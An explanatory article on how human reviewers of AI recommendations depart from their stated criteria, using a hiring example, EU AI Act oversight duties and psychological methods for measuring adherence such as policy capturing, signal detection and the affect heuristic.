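# Do people who review AI recommendations keep to the criteria they stated?

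## Reviewers, stated criteria and AI recommendations

In human review of AI recommendations, an AI system proposes a decision and a person, the *reviewer*, makes it. The reviewer can accept, change or reject the recommendation. For example, a tool ranks job applicants and a recruiter chooses whom to interview, or a language model awards points to exam answers and a lecturer confirms or corrects them.

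Institutions often ask reviewers to state beforehand what they will judge by, or give them a list of considerations. These considerations, and the importance each is supposed to have, are the reviewer's *stated criteria*. The reviewer's decisions may depend on a feeling about the case, on criteria that changed during the review, or on the recommendation itself instead of the stated criteria, and the reviewer may not be able to tell which.

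### One interview place, two applicants

In an invented case, a recruiter is hiring a payroll administrator for a hospital. Before opening any files, she writes down three criteria: payroll experience (which counts for half), the result of a work test, and clear writing. When she opens the files, a screening tool has already labelled each applicant. Two people are competing for the last interview place. The scores below show how a careful colleague would rate them out of ten if he applied her criteria as written.

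| | Weight | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll experience | 50% | 8 | 4 |
| Work test | 30% | 7 | 8 |
| Clear writing | 20% | 4 | 9 |
| Weighted total | | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Tool's label | | low fit | high fit |

In a *conflict case*, the stated criteria and the AI's recommendation point to different decisions, as when the criteria favour A and the tool recommends B. These cases matter because when the two agree, the decision doesn't show which one the reviewer followed. If the tool had also recommended A, a recruiter who weighed everything as promised and one who read only the label would both be expected to interview A.

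If she invites A, she makes an *override*, a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. *Adherence* is the degree to which a reviewer's decisions match what the stated criteria imply. Here the criteria imply an override, but for the next pair of files they might imply accepting the label, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of adherence.

The set-up is realistic. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a collection of worked examples for the European Union's AI law, describes a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and returns scores, rankings or labels such as "high fit". Recruiters in the example can override the tool, but its scores remain a primary input to their decisions.

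### Four ways to part from the criteria

Say the recruiter invites B. At least four different things could have happened.

The recruiter may have liked B because the covering letter was warm and funny, and made up her mind before she reached the employment history. Psychologists call a quick feeling that something is good or bad *affect*, and they call using that feeling to answer a question about risk, benefit or quality the *affect heuristic*. Theories of fast and slow thinking try to explain when this happens. If this is the problem, the recruiter could score each criterion separately before giving an overall verdict, or someone could remove from the file anything that stirs feelings but has no bearing on a criterion.

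Or she may have reinterpreted the criteria. B once kept the books for a family restaurant, and the recruiter, who would like to meet B, decides that this counts as payroll experience. B's score for experience goes from 4 to 6, the total rises to 7.2, and B wins. The score sheet will not reveal this, because she fills it in herself and the sum is correct. *Pre-commitment*, which means fixing criteria and weights before seeing the case or the recommendation, might reveal it, provided that she also fixes what counts as payroll experience. Such changes are not always self-serving, because reading real files can teach a reviewer that her definition was a bad one. A change in criteria brought about by judging cases is called *criteria drift*. A reviewer who changed her definition honestly would rescore A under the new one as well.

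A third possibility is that she saw "high fit", had forty more files to read, and moved on. *Automation bias* is following an automated recommendation when other available information shows it to be wrong. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on older research into automation to describe how people rely on a system's output instead of searching for information themselves. They also note the opposite failure, in which people who trust the system too little, or themselves too much, override accurate outputs. A sharper definition of payroll experience does not help a recruiter who is not consulting it. She needs time to form her own judgement, and she needs to record it before the label appears.

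Reviewers can have very little time to apply stated criteria. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists checked the points that a language model had awarded to student answers. They had a printed sample solution, which is a very explicit form of stated criteria, but only 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or under 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them all anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. One approach they liked better was to concentrate on the answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. That is a reasonable way to cope with the task, but it means that reviewers choose which answers to compare with the sample solution by how much they enjoy grading them. The workshops were meant to inform interface design, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how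 often it occurs.

Finally, the recruiter may have chosen B for no particular reason. Her weighting varies from one file to the next, and on another afternoon she would have invited A from the same files. A warning about bias would not help her, because she has no consistent leaning to correct. It would help to have a formula add up her scores, or to average them with those of a second reviewer who works independently. Someone could also check past decisions for this inconsistency. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that searches anonymised hiring records, including CV scores, interview notes and outcomes, for biases and inconsistencies. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply to it because it only analyses completed decisions.

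Actual reviewers will mix these faults, and B's charming letter probably contributed to the recruiter's sudden respect for the restaurant's books. Identifying the fault still matters for choosing a remedy, since hiding the tool's label won't help a recruiter who was won over by a letter. The remedies above are the obvious ones for each fault, and experiments are needed to test whether they work.

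Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer help to explain why no single remedy is enough. The overseer must be able to affect the outcome (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), control her own actions and attention (self-control), and want to do what the role requires (fitting intentions). A recruiter with 15 seconds per file lacks sufficient epistemic access, and training her to be conscientious will not provide it. A recruiter who bends a definition because she wants B to be selected knows enough but has the wrong intention. However, none of the four conditions clearly covers ordinary inconsistency in a rested, informed and well-meaning person, which may well be common.

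### Keeping to criteria and deciding well

Inviting A is the choice that the criteria in the table imply, which may not be the right choice. If length of experience has little to do with who runs a payroll well, a recruiter who gives it half the weight will choose badly even if she follows her criteria perfectly. Some criteria do harm. For example, a rule against gaps in employment turns away people who spent two years looking after a parent, and the more consistently a reviewer applies it, the more of them she turns away.

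Departing from the stated criteria can also be right. B may have used the payroll software that the hospital is about to install, which nobody thought of when the criteria were drawn up. Or the tool may have picked up something real in B's record that the three criteria miss. In that case, the recruiter who followed the label did better than she would have by following her own criteria, and the definition of automation bias does not cover her. Sterz and colleagues list, as one of the hopes behind human oversight, that people may be better than AI systems at judging single or unusual cases, but reviewers cannot fulfil that hope if they may never depart from a list of criteria.

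A reviewer's explanation may not show whether an exception to the criteria was justified. A perceptive recruiter and one who was merely charmed would both say, "There was something about this applicant that the criteria didn't capture."

Adherence is worth studying separately from accuracy, partly because accuracy often can't be measured. The hospital will find out how B does in the job, but never how A would have done. Someone can check adherence the same week, using only the criteria, the files and the decisions. Adherence also matters for a reason unrelated to prediction. If the hospital tells applicants what it will judge them by and then judges them by something else, A has a complaint even if B turns out to be excellent.

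### Why institutions put a person there

Institutions rely on reviewers to apply standards that the system may fail to apply. In the European Commission's ranking example, the tool could rank candidates of a certain gender or candidates with disabilities lower, or exclude them, and part of the recruiter's job is to notice this. If she in fact bases her decision on the ranking, her review adds only a signature, and if she bases it on her feelings, she introduces a second source of error. Sterz and colleagues, drawing on earlier critics, also note the irony that organisations adopt many of these systems to improve on human experts and then appoint the same experts to supervise them.

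*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. It defines human oversight of an AI system as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" in using the system for a specific task. Oversight may be supported by technology and is often spread across an organisation that has legal and economic requirements to meet. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when "professional judgment, established criteria, or legal provisions" indicate that its processes, outputs or context of use create a risk that calls for action. Oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe.

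This definition leaves room for the recruiter to make justified exceptions, because established criteria are only one of three grounds for stepping in and professional judgement is another. It also assesses oversight by the harm avoided, so a reviewer could keep to her criteria throughout and still be an ineffective overseer if the criteria did not cover the harm.

The definition also covers more people than the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task, such as a radiologist reading scans with an AI tool, from oversight of that task, such as a senior radiologist auditing the resulting decisions. The hospital's recruiter mainly does the task, but when she corrects a single output before it does damage, she is also doing what they call real-time oversight. They warn that overseers can miss errors and introduce their own inaccuracies and biases, and that a badly designed arrangement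 can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real means to do so. These warnings apply to the recruiter in either role.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruiting and selecting people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) address which systems belong in this class. As the law firm Arthur Cox reads them, human involvement does not affect a system's classification, and the oversight requirement applies once a system is classed as high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and they leave guidance on the high-risk requirements themselves to later documents.

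The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is mostly about how providers, the companies that supply the systems, must build them. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it are able to

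- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias, in particular where the system gives recommendations for people to decide on;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar.

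The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Of the four ways reviewers depart from their criteria, Article 14 names only one, following the recommendation regardless of them, and it calls for awareness of that tendency. A recruiter can know about automation bias and still accept forty recommendations without checking them. The article also sets no conditions on the grounds for an override. Under Article 14, she may reject a recommendation because it conflicts with her criteria or because she dislikes the applicant's hobbies, although other laws may restrict her reasons. The article doesn't require reviewers to have criteria or to keep to them.

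None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk duties were due to apply to recruitment tools on 2 August. It moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI, such as safety components, in products that other EU legislation already regulates. Legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were late. A system on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, but it softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, without having to guarantee that any individual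 reaches a particular level.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts decisions that seriously affect people and rely solely on automated processing. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that under the official guidelines, a decision with a human reviewer falls outside this category only if the reviewer's involvement is meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must consider information from sources other than the system. But the GDPR sets no standard for the quality of the reviewer's decision. Levitina argues that organisations should assess their reviewers' qualifications and performance, just as they assess the software.

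*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. An inspector can confirm that a recruiter who reviews AI recommendations has an override button on her screen and has attended a course on automation bias. But to learn why she chose one candidate over another, the inspector would need criteria she had written down before opening the files, and enough of her decisions to compare with them.

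## How adherence to stated criteria is measured

To measure adherence, a researcher works out what the stated criteria imply for each case and compares that with what the reviewer decided. The usual tool is the *additive model*, which gives each case a total:

V(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(x)

Here x is the case, vᵢ(x) is its score on criterion i, wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, and Σ means "add over all criteria". The weights sum to 1. The hospital recruiter's table was an additive model with three criteria.

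For another vacancy, suppose a recruiter states weights of 0.6 for a work sample, 0.3 for experience and 0.1 for an interview. Applicant A scores 8, 6 and 3 on these criteria, and applicant B scores 5, 5 and 9.

- A: 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.9
- B: 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4

The recruiter picks B anyway. Weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 would explain her choice:

- A: 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.1
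- B: 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.0

A single choice can't show that she really gives the interview half the weight. Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 would also put B ahead, though narrowly. So would a private rule that nobody who scores below 4 at interview gets the job, and she may also have misread a file. It takes many decisions to narrow down the possibilities.

### Recovering weights from decisions

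*Policy capturing* is a way of inferring a reviewer's weights from what she does. Researchers give her a long series of files, record her rating of each one, and fit an equation:

rating = a + b₁ × work sample + b₂ × experience + b₃ × interview + residual

The residual is the gap between her actual rating and the rating the rest of the equation predicts. Linear regression finds the values of a and the b's that minimize the sum of the squared gaps. Each b reflects how much weight she gives a criterion. For example, if two files are alike except that one has an extra point for the interview, and she rates that file half a point higher on average across such pairs, then b₃ is 0.5. Regression in effect makes this comparison across all the files at once, even if no two are otherwise alike. A researcher can divide each b by the sum of the b's to get the *fitted weights* and compare them with the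 *stated weights*. For yes-or-no decisions, logistic regression estimates the b's by modeling the probability of a yes.

The method comes from the *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In this model, people judge something they can't observe directly, such as how well an applicant will do the job, through a set of cues that are each only partly reliable. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, trace policy capturing to 1955, when Kenneth Hammond applied Brunswik's model to the judgements of clinical psychologists. They give the model's main equation in simplified form:

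rₐ ≈ G × Rₑ × Rₛ

The left side, rₐ, is the correlation between a person's judgements and the true outcomes. Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the outcomes. Rₛ measures how well the same cues predict the person's judgements, and so how consistent she is. G is the correlation between the predictions of two equations, one fitted to the outcomes and one to her judgements.

Researchers normally use this equation to study accuracy, but they can adapt it to measure adherence by replacing the true outcomes with the totals that the stated criteria imply. An additive equation fits those totals perfectly, so Rₑ is 1 and rₐ = G × Rₛ. Adherence is then the product of how closely the reviewer's actual weighting resembles the stated one (G) and how consistently she applies it (Rₛ).

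Suppose that the three criteria are uncorrelated and vary equally from file to file. A recruiter who states weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 but uses 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 has a G of about 0.69. If her consistency is 0.70, her decisions correlate 0.49 with her stated criteria. A colleague who uses exactly the weights she stated, but with a consistency of only 0.49, has the same correlation. To follow their criteria more closely, the first recruiter would need to change how much weight she gives interviews, while the second could have a spreadsheet add up her scores.

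Consistency this low is not unusual. Doherty and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which 16 insurance agency managers judged profiles, each with 66 pieces of information, drawn from a company's hiring files. When the researchers tested the fitted equations on held-back files, the managers' consistency ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. The consistency of the managers' averaged judgements was 0.74.

### What can distort the fitted weights

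A reviewer can have a low Rₛ without being inconsistent, because the residual also includes whatever the equation leaves out, such as an unrecorded consideration or a rule that isn't additive. The direct test of inconsistency is to show her some of the same files twice. Researchers also use this test on people who rate language-model answers. In a 1978 salary study that Doherty and colleagues describe, 42 academics at Bowling Green State University assigned salaries to 175 faculty profiles, and the researchers repeated 25 profiles to check for inconsistency.

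Inconsistency limits how high adherence can go. A reviewer who uses the right weights but slips at random on one yes-or-no decision in ten will match her criteria 90% of the time, and will make the same decision 82% of the time if she reviews a file twice. If she matches her criteria about as often as her slips would predict, the slips can explain the mismatches without a hidden motive.

Correlated criteria are a harder problem. If applicants with good work samples nearly always have long experience too, a recruiter who looks only at experience will give almost the same ratings as one who looks only at work samples, and regression cannot reliably tell them apart. The weights can also be misleading. *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights* (John and Edwards, 1978) discusses an experiment in which each criterion taken alone had a moderate positive correlation with the right answer,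 between 0.42 and 0.53. Yet the regression weights for one task with four criteria were 0.63, −0.15, 0.16 and 0.40. Someone who read only the weights would think that a high score on the second criterion counted against a case.

Overlap between criteria also makes bad stated weights hard to detect, because almost any positive weights then produce similar totals. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing applicant files in which the criteria vary independently, but some of the resulting applicants will be very unusual, such as someone with twenty years' experience and a very poor work sample.

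"Importance" also has several statistical definitions, which often disagree when criteria are correlated. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for the raw-score regression weight, the expected change in the overall rating for each extra point on a criterion. Some alternatives also depend on how much a criterion varies in the files. Suppose everyone on a shortlist scores 7 or 8 for the work sample, while interview scores run from 2 to 9. Under the recruiter's stated weights, differences in work samples can change the total by at most 0.6 (0.6 × 1), and differences in interviews by as much as 0.7 (0.1 × 7). An observer could easily conclude that she cares about interviews at least as much as work samples, although she has followed her weights exactly. Raw-score weights avoid this mistake, but the estimate for the work sample will be imprecise because its scores vary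 so little.

Reviewers' stated weights have the same ambiguity. A reviewer who says "the work sample matters most" could mean the difference between scores of 7 and 8, or between 0 and 10, so some methods of asking for weights specify the range.

An additive equation can also misdescribe a reviewer who uses a different kind of rule. If the recruiter rejects everyone who scored below 4 at interview and otherwise applies her stated weights, she will choose B over A, who scored 3. A regression on many such decisions will probably overestimate the weight she gives interviews. She has still departed from her criteria, which mention no cut-off, but advising her to care less about interviews in general would be wrong, because above the cut-off she already gives them their stated weight.

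Non-additive rules are common, at least among consumers. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, with nine attributes each. They fitted several possible rules to each person's choices. The additive rule with graded weights best described the choices of only 40% of people. The others took shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute.

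Finally, all of these calculations need scores for each criterion, and those scores have to come from someone other than the reviewer or from a definition the reviewer fixed in advance. The hospital recruiter who counted keeping a family restaurant's books as payroll experience, for example, would pass any test based on her own scores.

### Counting conflict cases

Researchers who lack enough files for a regression can count how often the reviewer's decision matches the one that the criteria imply. When an AI system makes recommendations, the overall count can be very misleading. Suppose that a recruiter makes 40 yes-or-no decisions and that 28 of them, or 70%, match her stated criteria. The picture changes once the conflict cases are separated from the rest:

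| | Cases | Decisions that match the criteria | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agrees with the criteria | 30 | 25 | 83% |
| AI contradicts the criteria | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| All cases | 40 | 28 | 70% |

In the 10 cases where the AI's recommendation conflicted with her criteria, the recruiter followed the AI seven times. Her overall adherence of 70% looks high only because the AI's recommendations matched her criteria in the other 30 of the 40 cases. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation without opening a file would have scored 75%, higher than she did.

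Agreement with the AI is no better a measure. This recruiter agreed with it in 32 of 40 cases, and in 25 of those she was also doing what her criteria required. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues argue that neither agreement nor the number of times people change their minds is enough to measure an AI system's effect on decisions. They applied finer measures to four medical studies with 330 practitioners and over 15,000 decisions. Agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely between studies.

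Ten conflict cases are very few, and many are likely to be close calls, because a reasonably good AI system's recommendations will tend to conflict with the criteria when applicants' totals are nearly equal. If all ten were so close that the recruiter was in effect tossing a coin, she would side with her criteria three times or fewer in about one in six such sets of ten. Researchers can address both problems by constructing more conflict cases and making some of them clear-cut.

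Even if a reviewer follows many recommendations that clearly conflict with her stated criteria, this doesn't prove that they changed her mind. Something in the files that the criteria leave out may have influenced both her decisions and the AI's recommendations. To test whether the recommendations changed reviewers' decisions, researchers can have similar reviewers judge the same files without seeing the recommendations, or record each reviewer's decision before and after she sees the recommendation.

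### Sensitivity and the acceptance threshold

A reviewer can accept too many bad recommendations because she can't tell them from good ones, or because she can tell them apart fairly well but accepts anything that looks plausible. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide under uncertainty whether something is present, has a separate measure for each.

Call a recommendation good if the stated criteria support it. The hit rate, H, is the proportion of good recommendations that the reviewer accepts, and the false alarm rate, F, is the proportion of bad ones that she accepts. The function z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are

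d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is a reviewer's ability to tell good recommendations from bad. The *acceptance threshold*, c, is how much evidence she needs before she accepts one. Signal detection theorists call this threshold the criterion, hence the letter c, but it is unrelated to the criteria she stated. A threshold of zero means she is as likely to reject a good recommendation as to accept a bad one, and a negative threshold means she leans towards accepting.

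| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Second reviewer | 0.93 | 0.31 | 1.97 | −0.49 |

These two reviewers are almost equally good at telling good recommendations from bad ones. But given 100 of each, the first would wrongly accept 16 and wrongly reject 16, while the second would wrongly accept 31 and wrongly reject only 7. This difference is barely visible in their overall accuracy, which is 84% for the first and 81% for the second. Benk and Miller (2026) use these formulas in an experiment with AI advice in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They point out that in forensic work, a low threshold raises the risk of false accusations even if accuracy remains high.

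The recruiter with 40 decisions accepted 25 of the 30 recommendations that her criteria supported and 7 of the 10 that they opposed. Scored in the same way, she has a d′ of about 0.44 and a c of about −0.75. So she has both failings, because she accepts recommendations readily and her criteria have little effect on which ones she accepts. Warnings about trusting AI might raise her threshold, but they would not help her see which recommendations conflict with her criteria.

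A low threshold, where the reviewer accepts on modest evidence, can be sensible if the AI is nearly always right or if wrongly rejecting someone is much worse than wrongly accepting them.

The formulas also work if "good" means correct instead of supported by the criteria, which is how Benk and Miller use them. A reviewer who faithfully follows bad criteria will have high sensitivity if "good" means supported by the criteria, but low sensitivity if it means correct. Anyone who reports a d′ for human oversight should therefore say which definition they used.

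### Whether people know what they judge by

Stated criteria can be a standard reviewers are meant to follow or a description of how they already decide. If a hospital tells a recruiter how much weight to give each criterion, she can knowingly depart from those weights. But institutions also ask experienced reviewers to write down what they look for, assuming they know. If they don't, low adherence may only mean that the list was wrong from the start.

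Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

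The same article reports a study by Nisbett and Bellows that is closer to a reviewer's work. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file described her as attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated her, then said how each fact had affected their ratings. The researchers compared the groups' ratings to find how much each fact had actually mattered.

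For ratings of intelligence, the effects that readers reported correlated 0.94 with the real effects. The correlation was −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. People who had only heard a summary of the five facts guessed their effects about as accurately as the readers did on every rating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers, like the people who guessed, were applying common theories about what affects such judgements rather than introspecting, and that the theory about intelligence happened to be right.

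This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Each of those correlations rests on only five facts. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. They also acknowledge that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that many later writers misread the stocking study as proof that introspection is untrustworthy, because they misidentified what the shoppers were supposed to introspect about. Position is also an influence that no shopper would have listed as a criterion. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers can miss such influences, which might include the order of the files, but weaker evidence that they don't know how they weigh experience against a work sample.

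Policy-capturing studies address that second question directly, but their results conflict. According to John and Edwards, a 1971 review had found that stated weights were usually poor, but later research did not confirm this. In the Bowling Green salary study, 40 of the academics also stated their weights. For all 40, the fitted weights predicted the salaries they had assigned to other profiles better than the stated weights did. This comparison favours the fitted weights, because regression chooses weights to reproduce a person's judgements, and few people could divide up the importance of 28 variables with any precision. How far stated weights fall short seems to depend on the rule people use. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* found that regression was more accurate overall, but that the two kinds of weights gave very similar predictions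 for people whose stated policy was essentially linear.

John and Edwards made up for the lack of a correct answer by teaching people one. Students priced 100 imaginary diamonds from ratings of cut, colour, clarity and carat weight, and after each guess a computer showed them the true price. The computer calculated this price by multiplying the ratings by 200, 50, 100 and 400 respectively, then adding the results together with a constant and some random error. Afterwards, the students stated how important each quality was. Across two experiments with 17 students, prices calculated from the stated weights were close to those calculated from the true weights.

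The students were less good at using what they had learned. In the first experiment, with nine students, prices calculated from their stated weights typically correlated about 0.7 with the prices they gave in the last 50 trials, compared with 0.80 for fitted weights. Three students stated weights that did not match how they had been pricing. A student who knows that carat matters most but doesn't price accordingly has a problem with adherence rather than self-knowledge.

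People may also recognise a policy that they can't put into numbers. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 40 accounting students each rated 160 job offers with 19 attributes. Eleven of them later tried to pick out the weights fitted to their own ratings from those of all 40 students. Seven succeeded, when hardly any would have by chance. Doherty and colleagues compare this with being unable to describe your own face but recognising it in a photograph.

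The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris and colleagues, who criticise the early studies for assuming that everyone used the additive rule. Their participants made 100 choices and then reported the weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had expected 0.44 for the homes. Around half of the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid more for accurate answers, identified the weights less accurately than the participant did. This is hard to reconcile with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people know no more than an onlooker.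 But participants' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. With a language model's help, they wrote 16 email scenarios covering every combination of urgent or not, high or low effort, important or less important sender, and routine or novel request. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose which email in each pair they would rather have AI help draft, for a total of 750 choices. Participants then ranked the four factors by importance.

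People ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06, and effort second, with 2.18. But across the 16 scenarios, the strength of people's preference for help had a correlation of about zero with urgency and 0.597 with effort. Lai and colleagues also used different weights to predict individual choices. Weights based on the stated ranking were right 57.7% of the time, equal weights 58.9%, and weights based on behaviour 61.3%.

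Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. Average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18 are nearly a tie, yet the stated-preference weights gave urgency 40% and effort 30%. The behavioural weights apparently came from the same choices they were then used to predict, which gave them an advantage, but they outperformed the stated-preference weights by less than four percentage points. The correlations are based on 16 scenario averages that pool all 50 people. If urgency made some people want help and others want to write the email themselves, the two effects would cancel out, and everyone who named urgency could still be right about what influenced them. Estimating weights for each person, as Morris and colleagues did, solves this problem. Weijters and Baumgartner, in *Analyzing Policy Capturing Data Using Structural Equation Modeling for Within-Subject Experiments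 (SEMWISE)*, present another method that allows weights to differ between people.

The study does show that explanations changed with time. Urgency appeared in 20% of the reasons people gave immediately after each choice, but in 66% of their accounts at the end. An institution that surveys reviewers annually about their criteria may therefore get different answers than if it asked after each case. In both this study and that of Morris and colleagues, people chose first and described their weights afterwards. Stating criteria beforehand is harder, because a reviewer must predict how she will judge files she hasn't seen.

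## How feelings can take the place of criteria

The hospital recruiter from the earlier example could remember all three of her criteria, agree with them, and still invite applicant B because she enjoyed the covering letter. Psychologists explain such lapses by proposing that people often have an answer before they reason deliberately, and that this early answer may belong to an easier question than the one they are supposed to be considering.

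### The answer that comes first

Dual-process theories hold that people think in two ways. The psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich set out a widely used version in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). Type 1 processes start automatically when triggered and need little working memory, the limited capacity for holding information while using it. Type 2 processes depend on working memory and let people reason about hypothetical situations. Type 1 processes are usually faster and Type 2 processes usually take more effort, but Evans and Stanovich don't define the types by speed or effort.

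In their account, Type 1 processes supply a default answer, and Type 2 processes may or may not intervene. Suppose the recruiter already thinks B is a strong applicant when she finishes B's letter. She may then compare B's employment history with her first criterion, notice that B has little payroll experience, and correct her opinion. Or she may look through the file and endorse her original opinion, perhaps after finding a reason for it. If nothing makes her doubt that opinion, she may never examine it. A manager watching her could not easily tell correcting from endorsing, since both involve a few minutes of reading the file. Time spent on a case is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer applied her criteria to it.

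In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick named the practice of answering one question in place of another *attribute substitution*. It happens when a person has to judge something that is hard to assess, a related property comes to mind more easily, and the person uses the easier property without catching the mistake. In one of their examples, a 1973 study, people read a short description of a graduate student called Tom W. One group ranked nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. Another group ranked them by how likely Tom was to be studying each field, which should also depend on how many students the field has. The two groups' average rankings correlated at 0.97, so the second group had also been judging by similarity.

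It is hard for the recruiter to judge whether an applicant meets the criteria, because she has to find the evidence for each criterion, score it, and combine three scores with unequal weights. She can easily judge whether she likes the applicant, and has already done so by the end of the letter. Both judgments fit on the same ten-point scale, so her form will look normal whichever one she records.

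Experiments on logic show how this can happen even when people have an explicit criterion in front of them. In *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983), Evans, Barston and Pollard told participants to accept a conclusion only if it followed logically from the premises. Some of the conclusions were believable and others were not. Participants accepted these proportions:

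| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% |

When logic and belief agreed, participants were right about nine times in ten. When they conflicted, participants were right 56% of the time if the conclusion followed from the premises and 29% of the time if it did not. These resemble the conflict cases in AI review, with the participant's own beliefs in the role of the AI. The criterion still had some effect, since participants accepted more of the conclusions that followed, whether believable or not. A reviewer who is influenced by something other than her criteria may likewise still be partly applying them.

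The affect heuristic is the form of attribute substitution in which people judge how good or bad something feels in place of a property that is harder to judge. Belief and many other Type 1 answers are not feelings. For example, a reviewer who clicks "accept" for the fortieth time may be acting from habit, with no feelings about the case.

### Testing the affect heuristic

Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, say that people can have an affective response without being conscious of it. Reviewers may therefore not be able to report reliably whether such a response influenced them. Researchers have mostly looked for indirect signs, the best known of which involves risk and benefit.

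Dangerous things tend to be useful, because societies usually ban the ones that aren't. Yet people tend to rate technologies they see as risky as less beneficial. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposes that people base both their risk and benefit ratings on one overall feeling about a technology, such as pesticides. If so, the negative relationship between the two ratings should become stronger when people have less opportunity to think.

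Their first experiment tested this with 54 psychology students in Western Australia, who rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars and chemical plants. Half of them saw a clock that ran out after 5.2 seconds for each item. The researchers calculated a correlation between risk and benefit for each student, leaving out two extreme items, cigarettes and solar power. It averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that only approached statistical significance. The result looked stronger when they calculated a correlation for each item, to see whether students who rated it as more beneficial also rated it as less risky. These correlations averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and 19 of the 23 were more negative under pressure.

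The students without a clock could take as long as they liked, but they spent only about 5.5 seconds on each item, compared with 4.4 seconds for the others. The small gap in time makes the difference between the groups more surprising. But because both groups judged quickly, the experiment can't show what happens when someone deliberates for several minutes.

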